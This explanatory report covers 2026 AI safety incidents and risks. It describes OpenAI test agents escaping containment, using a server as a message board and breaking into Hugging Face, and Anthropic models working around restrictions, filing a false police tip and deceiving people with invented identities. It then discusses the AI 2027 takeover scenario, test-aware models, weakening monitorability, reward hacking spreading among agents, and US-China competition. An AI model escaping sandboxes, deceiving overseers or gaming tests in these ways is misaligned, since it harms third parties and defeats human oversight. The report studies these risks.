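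| June 27 | Agents probing the internal network during ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Agents had taken control of the software server, which had crashed | Staff took it offline, closed known holes and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual use of internal credentials | Staff investigated and began shutting ExploitGym down |
| September 20 | A research model contacting an outside chatbot | Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later |

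The June decision is the hardest to excuse. Responders had already worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. Eight days later, the leaders handling the crash did not understand what the agents' communication meant. Their repairs wiped the board, but nobody had dealt with the behavior behind it, and agents were back on the internet the day after testing resumed.

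OpenAI also had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The public learned about the May and June warnings five weeks later. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post the same day that they "should have".

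From July 20 on, OpenAI changed its practices in response to the warning. The company shut down the internal research model behind most of the attack, along with closely related models. It paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also delayed Astra, its next major model, which it judged might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Its reasoning monitors now have to cover more training and testing, and the monitored work takes about 20% more computing power as a result, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

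In September, monitors flagged the research model in under 15 minutes, but the run continued for hours. OpenAI acknowledged that its automatic stopping mechanism had failed. It suspended training of its most advanced models for 11 days, used its own agents to look for other ways out, and resumed on October 1 with a stored copy of the web instead of the live one. Astra's delay was also temporary, and by December OpenAI had released that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

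### The government response

A group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop this kind of testing until it could show that the testing was safe, and to protect employees who report harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

California went further and sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its conduct is a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that harms the public at large.

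OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). "Lost control" presumably means temporary escapes, since OpenAI could still shut the agents down. The company replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published.

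Bonta also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two would owe a total of $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices would probably matter more than the penalties.

The federal government put less pressure on OpenAI. In September President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). As of early December, OpenAI still decided for itself when to stop and restart training runs.

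### Anthropic and the false police tip

Anthropic reported similar trouble on July 30, saying that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic then built a filter that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

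On October 9, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed more incidents. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable". Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a company that monitors only its strongest systems could miss such cases.

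This warning was not recognized at first, because the police had received one odd message among many and Anthropic had the records that could explain it. After investigating, the company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which was a firmer response than the damage alone required.

### A resignation and a report from inside

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, two months before his equity would have vested. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote on X that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had over 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

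In a TIME interview that appears in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon said he left because AI progress was speeding up and was not under control. He did not report a particular incident, a model to withdraw or a flaw to fix, so his warning was easy to repeat but hard to act on. Anthropic's alignment lead echoed his concerns and admitted that the company lacked a clear way to align such powerful AI, according to OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. Amodei called for the industry to slow down that month, but there is no public evidence that Coxon's resignation caused this.

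On November 24, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported wider unease at the two companies. It said both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Axios referred to "many employees" without giving a number, and outsiders cannot test the models.

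Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would keep the models from customers who might misuse them, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Anthropic likewise told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

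Six days later, Amodei announced the delay in training Anthropic's next model, but it is unclear whether the employees' worries influenced him.

### Why warnings lose their force

Models are told to hack in ExploitGym, so people can easily dismiss a hack as a model following instructions. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* described disagreement over whether OpenAI's disclosure was a publicity stunt. SANS Internet Storm Center's security analysis, *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, argued that the lasting lessons were old ones, such as isolating whatever runs code and monitoring credentials.

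That advice is sound, but it does not explain the agents' behavior. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but more than 90% of those active on the board at the time quickly joined in. When Anthropic later altered the record of one of its own incidents to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. The company called this behavior misaligned but narrow, and unlikely in ordinary use.

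Small incidents can also come to seem normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were supposed to keep hot gas in, but after the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They analyzed the damage, judged that there was enough safety margin and kept flying. When later flights came back with more damage, they used the same reasoning to accept it. The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them after NASA challenged the evidence, and all seven crew members died.

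Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed their own rules, and that each decision had seemed reasonable in light of the last. She did not find that they had knowingly gambled with lives. In 2003 investigators found a similar pattern behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia. Foam had often broken off the fuel tank on earlier flights without causing a disaster.

The June 27 decision at OpenAI resembles the early decisions about the seals, since staff knew of a violation and let the work continue. But one decision does not show a habit, and OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons. Its later rules require people to stop sooner, which is evidence against a habit. It would look like normalization if a company judged each escape by the harm it did. A false tip that ends up as spam is harmless, but a model that works around restrictions could do real damage with more access.

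NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger. OpenAI paused twice, once for about two weeks and once for 11 days, though nobody had died and the pauses covered only some of its work. NASA missed warnings without having a commercial rival, so competition isn't needed to explain why on-call staff misjudged an alert. But competition probably makes companies restart sooner and share less.

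Outsiders see only part of the evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and read over a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they reported no important redactions beyond those they noted. The agreed scope of their study limited them more, because it excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. They could explain what the agents did much better than why people had failed to stop the agents.

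Both companies have since given outsiders more access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees. The company can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic compared its arrangement to resident bank examiners, though METR can only report its findings and bank examiners answer to a regulator that can order a bank to change.

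Responsibility was also spread out. At OpenAI, one team saw the message board in May, on-call staff assessed the June alert, and other leaders handled the July crash. Anthropic and its testing partner misunderstood each other about an internet connection. In each case, several people had part of the information, but nobody put it together in time. OpenAI's new rules address this by specifying who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

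Slowing down first can also put a company at a disadvantage. When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that their release schedules might diverge. OpenAI said its response had come at "significant cost" and delayed its research.

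But the setback from pausing seems to have been bearable. Two weeks later Anthropic paused some of its training too, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic struggled to compete with OpenAI in the third quarter even though OpenAI paused twice in that period. A few weeks' delay does not ruin a leading developer, though this is little evidence about the effect of a year's delay.

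### Were the companies learning as they should?

A defender of the companies could say that safety normally improves this way. OpenAI published a similar argument about a different model on July 20, the day its staff linked their agents to the Hugging Face attack. During limited, monitored use inside the company, staff had seen unwanted behavior that earlier tests had missed. They paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access.

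The record after July partly supports this defense. In July, agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before an alert exposed them. In September, detection took less than 15 minutes, and the known result was a conversation with a chatbot rather than a break-in. The two companies also took similar precautions within about a week of each other. OpenAI moved its frontier training to a stored copy of the web, and Anthropic cut its evaluations off from the live internet.

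OpenAI could have learned this lesson in May or June, before anyone outside the company got hurt, but it made its largest changes only after its agents had attacked another company. The September run still continued for hours under rules that the company had just written to stop such runs quickly.

Learning from accidents also works only if people can recover from them. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials and rebuild its servers. If a much more capable model escaped, its developer might not get a chance to apply the lesson. Fast progress makes this worse, because by the time safeguards designed after one incident are ready, they may have to contain a much stronger model.

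Outsiders could test the defense against the full list of incidents. If similar escapes were becoming rarer and staff were stopping them sooner, even as the models grew stronger, that would be good evidence of learning. If staff were letting more serious escapes run for longer, the pattern would resemble the shuttle program before Challenger. OpenAI has the records needed to tell which is happening, and California alleges that the company has refused to hand over the details.

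## Loss of control over AI systems

In 2026 people could still shut down the AI agents that had broken out of their tests. Losing control would mean no longer being able to shut such agents down. The best-known account of how that could happen is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), a month-by-month scenario published by the AI Futures Project. Its two endings split when a company and the US government must decide how to respond to signs that their best AI is working against them. In the race ending they keep racing despite those signs, and by 2030 nearly everyone is dead.

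A story this specific is bound to be wrong in most details, but it breaks a vague fear into steps, each of which we can compare with the evidence.

### The race branch of AI 2027

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, trains its models to be good at AI research above all. In early 2026, Agent-1 speeds up the company's work on algorithms by 50%. By January 2027, Agent-2 has tripled the pace, and OpenBrain keeps that model for internal use. Chinese spies steal it in February, and DeepCent, a fictional company at the center of China's national AI project, starts using it. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, each a better and faster programmer than any human. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

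Agent-4 is misaligned because of how OpenBrain trained it. Most of the training rewarded success at hard tasks. Some of it rewarded honesty, but outside a narrow area, OpenBrain could not tell honest answers from ones that only looked honest. Both scored equally well. Agent-4 ends up driven to succeed at tasks and advance AI, and it treats most of its rules as obstacles.

The signs of this are ambiguous. Agent-4 does better at some alignment research when noise slightly disrupts its workings, as if it had been using some of its ability to do the work badly. Tools that measure its internal activity detect a lot of activity related to deception and AI takeover. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3 until it understands what is happening. But the tools are prone to false alarms, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

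A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear, because Agent-4 has become more careful. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve its own aims instead of OpenBrain's. China, now three months behind and frightened, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the president refuses because the United States is winning.

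Agent-5 gains power mostly by being useful. It gives officials excellent advice, and by the end of 2027 they depend on it. The AI systems that are supposed to monitor it are either obsolete or on its side. In 2028 it warns the US military about new Chinese weapons and offers to design better ones, while China's AI does the same in Beijing. Automated factories soon produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries make peace and replace both AIs with a shared successor, which secretly serves a bargain between the two AIs. In 2030 that successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion.

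In the scenario, people lose control of AI systems more than two years before the killing starts. Their last plausible chance to keep control is probably in December 2027, when the economy is booming and most people are optimistic.

### What competition adds at each step

A developer with no rivals would face many of the same problems.

| Step | What a lone developer would also face | What competition adds |
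|---|---|---|
| AI automates research | The same savings from handing work to AI | Less time to check the work |
| The AI becomes misaligned | The same flaws in training | Less time and compute for alignment research |
| Signs appear | The same ambiguous evidence | Secrecy, so fewer outsiders examine it |
| Leaders continue | The cost of a delay, and doubts about the evidence | The main argument for continuing |
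| AI enters government and industry | The same economic benefits | Pressure to put it in charge of weapons |
| Nobody can remove it | The same dependence on it | Fear that a rival would gain from a shutdown |

Competition mattered most at the vote, where the best argument for continuing was that a rival was two months behind. If one committee member had changed sides, the vote would have been tied. Real companies argue similarly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic responded to the White House accord by saying "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei has since conceded that the company could have handled this better.

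Two months would probably not have been enough anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told the 80,000 Hours Podcast in July 2026 that aligning a superintelligence would probably take more than a year. He expects that developers would have to stop several times and perhaps restart some training with a different design (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). OpenBrain would therefore have had to give up its entire lead. Tighter competition makes this even harder. In a later AI Futures Project scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain.

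A developer with no competitors could still fail, for example by misreading the same evidence, much as NASA misread its own before the Challenger disaster. But unlike OpenBrain, it could stop for two years without being overtaken.

### How the dates have moved

In the scenario, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, the best AI researchers in August and the best people at every intellectual task in December. These dates were always uncertain. The scenario's authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the first milestone, but their medians (the dates by which they gave AI a 50% chance of reaching it) ranged from 2028 to 2030. A later clarification on the scenario's website gives the range as 2028 to 2035.

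In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. That is a little over a year later than in the scenario, but he is only one of its five authors.

The forecast's dates depend heavily on how much AI speeds up research. The forecast estimates that people working without AI would need about 42 months to get from the first milestone to the second. It assumes that AI would make research 5 times as fast at the start of this period and 25 times as fast by the end, which cuts the 42 months to about four. If AI only doubled the speed throughout, the same work would take about 21 months.

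Real progress has not clearly fallen behind the scenario. METR's central estimate is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In the scenario, OpenBrain's overall pace of progress has also roughly doubled by January 2027, with algorithmic research going three times as fast and compute growing at its old rate. The comparison is loose because METR's estimate is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of Anthropic's acceleration.

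### Why METR thinks the risk is low

Anthropic regularly assesses the danger that its models are misaligned. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post on the new assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

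In its August assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be good at doing harm unnoticed, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is "very unlikely" to have escaped its tests. If such misalignment did exist, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges that it could be wrong, for example if a model's abilities and inclinations change suddenly as it grows, or if models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

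Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside, based on examples missing from the public version.

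This is good news about the models of July 2026, but it is little evidence about later ones. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, each stronger model removes some of that protection. A developer could make up for the loss with better safeguards and alignment, but METR found those parts of the case weak.

### Do better test results mean safer models?

An optimist can point out that models are behaving better in tests. In November 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2 would break out of a sandbox that the company had deliberately weakened. The test counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Help Net Security reported the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026):

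| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The gap between the two newer models is too small to matter, but Mythos 5 broke the rules more than twelve times as often as Mythos 5.2. Developers can clearly change this behavior, and quickly.

Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic said this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the same problem in a pre-release version, which considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

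Suppose a model always follows the rules when it suspects it is being tested and breaks them half the time when it doesn't. If it suspects this in 96% of tests but only 10% of real tasks, it will break the rules in 2% of the tests and 45% of the real tasks. The developer could measure the 2% rate accurately and still learn almost nothing about how the model behaves in real use.

There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model can consider that it might be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. If it also suspects tests during real work, it may behave well there too. But suspicion can also make real behavior worse, because a model that believes nothing around it is real has less reason to be careful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.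 Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the systems were real.

Developers can also reduce bad behavior in tests without changing what causes it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks. She adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control.

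Companies can watch models at work instead of relying on tests. They commonly have one AI read another's actions and the written reasoning it uses to plan them. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

In *AI 2027*, people lose this protection in March 2027, when OpenBrain lets its models reason in streams of numbers instead of words. *AI 2027* says its story would be more optimistic if AI systems still reasoned in mostly honest English when they took over research, because people could notice misalignment much more easily. Legible reasoning therefore needs protecting, but competition makes that harder. If a less readable design works better, a company that avoids it while its competitors don't will fall behind.

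### Cheating that spreads among agents

Developers often run agents in large teams, so testing one agent alone can miss what a group will do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents.

Vaid tested agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone. After they saw a teammate cheat and get away with it, 94% of them cheated. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating continued on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

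Low cheating rates for single agents are therefore less reassuring than they look. If one agent in a hundred starts to cheat by itself, a team of several hundred will probably contain a few that do, and the others may copy them. Punishing the first agent to cheat may not stop the copying, because the others seem to learn from the attempt as well as from the reward.

Vaid's agents copied shortcuts, though, and did not plot against people. In *AI 2027*, the copies of Agent-4 work together because they share aims. Vaid's results show that agents can go wrong together without any shared aim. This is a weaker claim than the scenario depends on, but such failures still make large teams of agents harder to supervise.

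### Will customers force companies to fix this?

Customers give developers a reason to fix the misbehavior they notice, so everyday cheating will probably keep falling. But in the scenario, Agent-4 does most of what OpenBrain asks because people would notice poor work and train it away. Customers would therefore get good service even if the scenario were coming true. They also never use the models that matter most in it. OpenBrain sells a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, and uses Agent-4 for research inside the company, where the only customer is OpenBrain itself, which is in a hurry.

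Kokotajlo also argues that a smart model that knows it is misaligned might hide this until it no longer has to, so the usual process of finding and fixing faults would fail for the most dangerous ones. This is possible in principle but hard to disprove, since a model with nothing to hide would behave the same way. The argument gives developers a reason to look inside models as well as at their behavior, but it is not evidence that any current model is hiding something.

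### Why would an AI want power?

A chess program can beat every human without having any goals outside chess, so a more capable system does not necessarily have broader goals. Moody (2026) argues in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that calling agents "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues.

People who fear an AI takeover reply that power is useful for almost any purpose. An agent with a large project will get further with more computing power and wider access, and it cannot finish if someone shuts it down. It can therefore have a reason to gather resources and resist interference even if it doesn't value power for its own sake.

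The incidents of 2026 fit part of this account. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given it internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious incident, according to Moody, an agent invented human identities and used them to deceive people.

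Anthropic traced this and similar incidents to poor security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In an earlier letter to Congress, the company had said some of the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but Mowshowitz notes that it later walked this back. Both faults could lead a model to take more access than its task allows, even if it has no desire for power.

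As far as anyone knows, these agents were only trying to finish their tasks. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found the four break-ins it already knew about, but no others as serious. This suggests such break-ins are rare. However, the search started by looking for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a model that stayed inside its sandbox and quietly did bad research.

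The scenario in *AI 2027* requires much more than AI systems overreaching on single tasks. *AI 2027* suggests that training could turn useful habits, such as gathering information and resources, into lasting aims, but it presents this as a best guess and says that researchers disagree about what aims such systems would have. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, thinks that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people. Someone who doubts that lasting aims would develop can accept all the evidence from 2026 and still put the risk much lower.

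### Which links are observed

In this table, a step is "observed" if people have seen it in real systems or experiments, "extrapolated" if it extends an existing trend, and "assumed" if it rests mainly on argument.

| Link in the chain | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI does a growing share of AI research | Observed | Developers' records and METR's study of Anthropic |
| AI takes over all of that research and makes it many times faster | Extrapolated | Recent acceleration, which a lack of compute could slow |
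| Models break rules to finish tasks | Observed | Tests and real incidents |
| Agents copy one another's cheating | Observed | Vaid's experiments |
| Models suspect tests and become harder to monitor | Observed | AISI's tests |
| Leaders continue despite serious signs of misalignment because a rival is close | Extrapolated | Safety policies that depend on competitors, and restarts after short pauses |
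| Copies of a model share lasting aims that conflict with people's | Assumed | Theories about the effects of training |
| A model secretly gives its successor those aims | Assumed | No known case outside the scenario |
| Governments and armies come to depend on AI | Extrapolated | Rapid adoption and military competition |
| AI becomes too powerful for people to remove | Assumed | Depends on all the links above |

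Competition mainly affects the extrapolated links, by pushing companies to automate sooner, continue after warnings and put AI into weapons. The assumed links depend more on how AI training works, and they would be a concern even if only one developer were building AI.

Researchers can test some of the scenario's assumptions now. They could check whether many copies of a model pursue the same unstated aim over several weeks, or whether a model that helps to train its successor moves the successor's aims toward its own. Finding either would make the scenario much more credible. Finding neither would be less informative, because the model might have recognized the test.

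## Dominance by one country or company

Even if developers solve alignment and AI systems reliably do what their owners tell them, people would still have to worry about who owns them. A country or company that got far enough ahead could gain a *decisive advantage* and dictate terms to all its rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), meant an advantage large enough to achieve "complete world domination."

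Being much stronger than everyone else may not be enough to dominate them. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States failed to impose its preferred government on a far weaker opponent. China has nuclear weapons and the world's second-largest economy, so the United States would need a much greater lead over China than it had over either country. But those wars failed partly because ruling an unwilling country takes many soldiers, police and officials, and obedient AI could do much of their work.

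### From a lead to a decisive advantage

The lead would first have to grow through research, and it could grow quickly if AI sped up research only for the leader. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, argues that a country with more chips will also pull ahead in algorithms, because it can run more experiments. A shortage of chips could still slow the leader, and the lead would stop growing if the follower could copy the leader's results fast enough.

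Better AI could then give the leader power over other countries' computers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Anthropic says that with the model's help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average in 2025. A government that got such a model first could use similar flaws to break into foreign networks. But a rival can repair its own networks, disconnect the most important ones and, a few months later, look for flaws with its own models. A cyberattack would be decisive only if it disabled the rival's forces, including its nuclear weapons, long enough for the attacker to do something permanent.

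Anthropic expects governments to field new AI for targeting or drone swarms within weeks. New missiles and submarines take years because it takes time to build factories and test the weapons. Even a monopoly on a terrible weapon can achieve little. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. American leaders had only about 50 bombs at the time and did not want another war.

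Economic growth would take a while to produce a decisive advantage. If the leader's economy grows by 10% a year and its rival's by 3%, the leader needs more than ten years to double its size relative to the rival. At 30% a year it needs only three, but no large economy has grown that fast for long. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) found no sign yet of the economy-wide productivity gains that would justify the spending on AI. China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2025, and it could get more growth out of slightly weaker models by adopting them faster than the United States does.

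The American advantage is clearest in chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. JPMorganChase does not expect a Chinese maker of lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, to threaten the Dutch leader ASML for at least a decade. But the United States shares this advantage with its allies, since it depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Those allies could stop cooperating if it began dictating terms to them too. China can also retaliate by withholding critical minerals.

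A single company would find all this harder. It has no army, its government can seize its data centers, and its closest rivals are often in the same country. It would probably need to work through a government or take one over.

### How far behind is China?

In mid-2026, most estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Researchers usually measure the lag by how much earlier an American model reached the same score. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this for cybersecurity, while Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) cover a wider range of skills.

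| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | About 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with closed models, on cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |

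DeepSeek said V4 was only three to six months behind. CAISI's longer estimate may be more accurate, because two of its nine tests used questions that developers could not have trained on.

In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models at front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. CAISI and AISI also tested K3 on turning known software flaws into working attacks, and it trailed the leading American models badly, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, though CAISI notes that the test has only 41 tasks.

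Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. Such figures can mislead when models get close to a perfect score. Suppose an American model solves 50% of a test and a Chinese model 45%, and a year later their successors solve 97% and 94%. The Chinese score has gone from 10% lower to 3% lower, but the Chinese model now fails twice as often as the American one, up from 1.1 times as often.

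Chinese models' lag behind American ones may be growing again. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu missed its November target for its next flagship model. Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses access to computing power abroad, which a new US rule restricts. According to Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. All these comparisons use released models, so they leave out any lead American companies have in unreleased ones.

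### How leads leak away

A trailing developer can partly catch up through *distillation*, which means training its model on answers from a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers in Shanghai did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and made 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models.

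A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason China had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Better safeguards against distillation partly caused Zhipu's delay, which suggests that distillation matters quite a lot. The Decoder suggests that it may also explain why K3 was weak at cyberattacks. This would make sense, because distillation can't copy skills that a model's developer stops it from showing to customers.

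Copying can also keep a lead from growing indefinitely. In the invented example below, the follower makes one unit of progress a month on its own and closes a fixed share of the gap by copying. The gap settles at the size where copying makes up for the leader's greater speed.

| Leader's progress per month | Share of the gap copied per month | Final gap | Final lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 10% | 10 units | 5 months |
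| 2 units | 5% | 20 units | 10 months |
| 4 units | 10% | 30 units | 7.5 months |

Halving the rate of copying doubles the lead. If the leader doubles its speed instead, the gap in capability triples but the lag in months grows by only half. The leader can therefore be pulling away in capability even when its lead in months looks fairly steady.

Open-weight releases spread capabilities even faster, because nobody has to copy anything. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, effective and easy to customize. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing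 the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

The report is good evidence that a technical lead does not automatically bring control of the market, but weaker evidence that China is gaining power over American companies. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing does, although the model's developer could have trained hidden behavior into it. Open weights also make it harder for any country or company to dominate, because any country with enough chips can run a model that is only months behind the best. This may not last, since both Anthropic and JPMorganChase see Chinese developers starting to withhold the weights of their strongest models.

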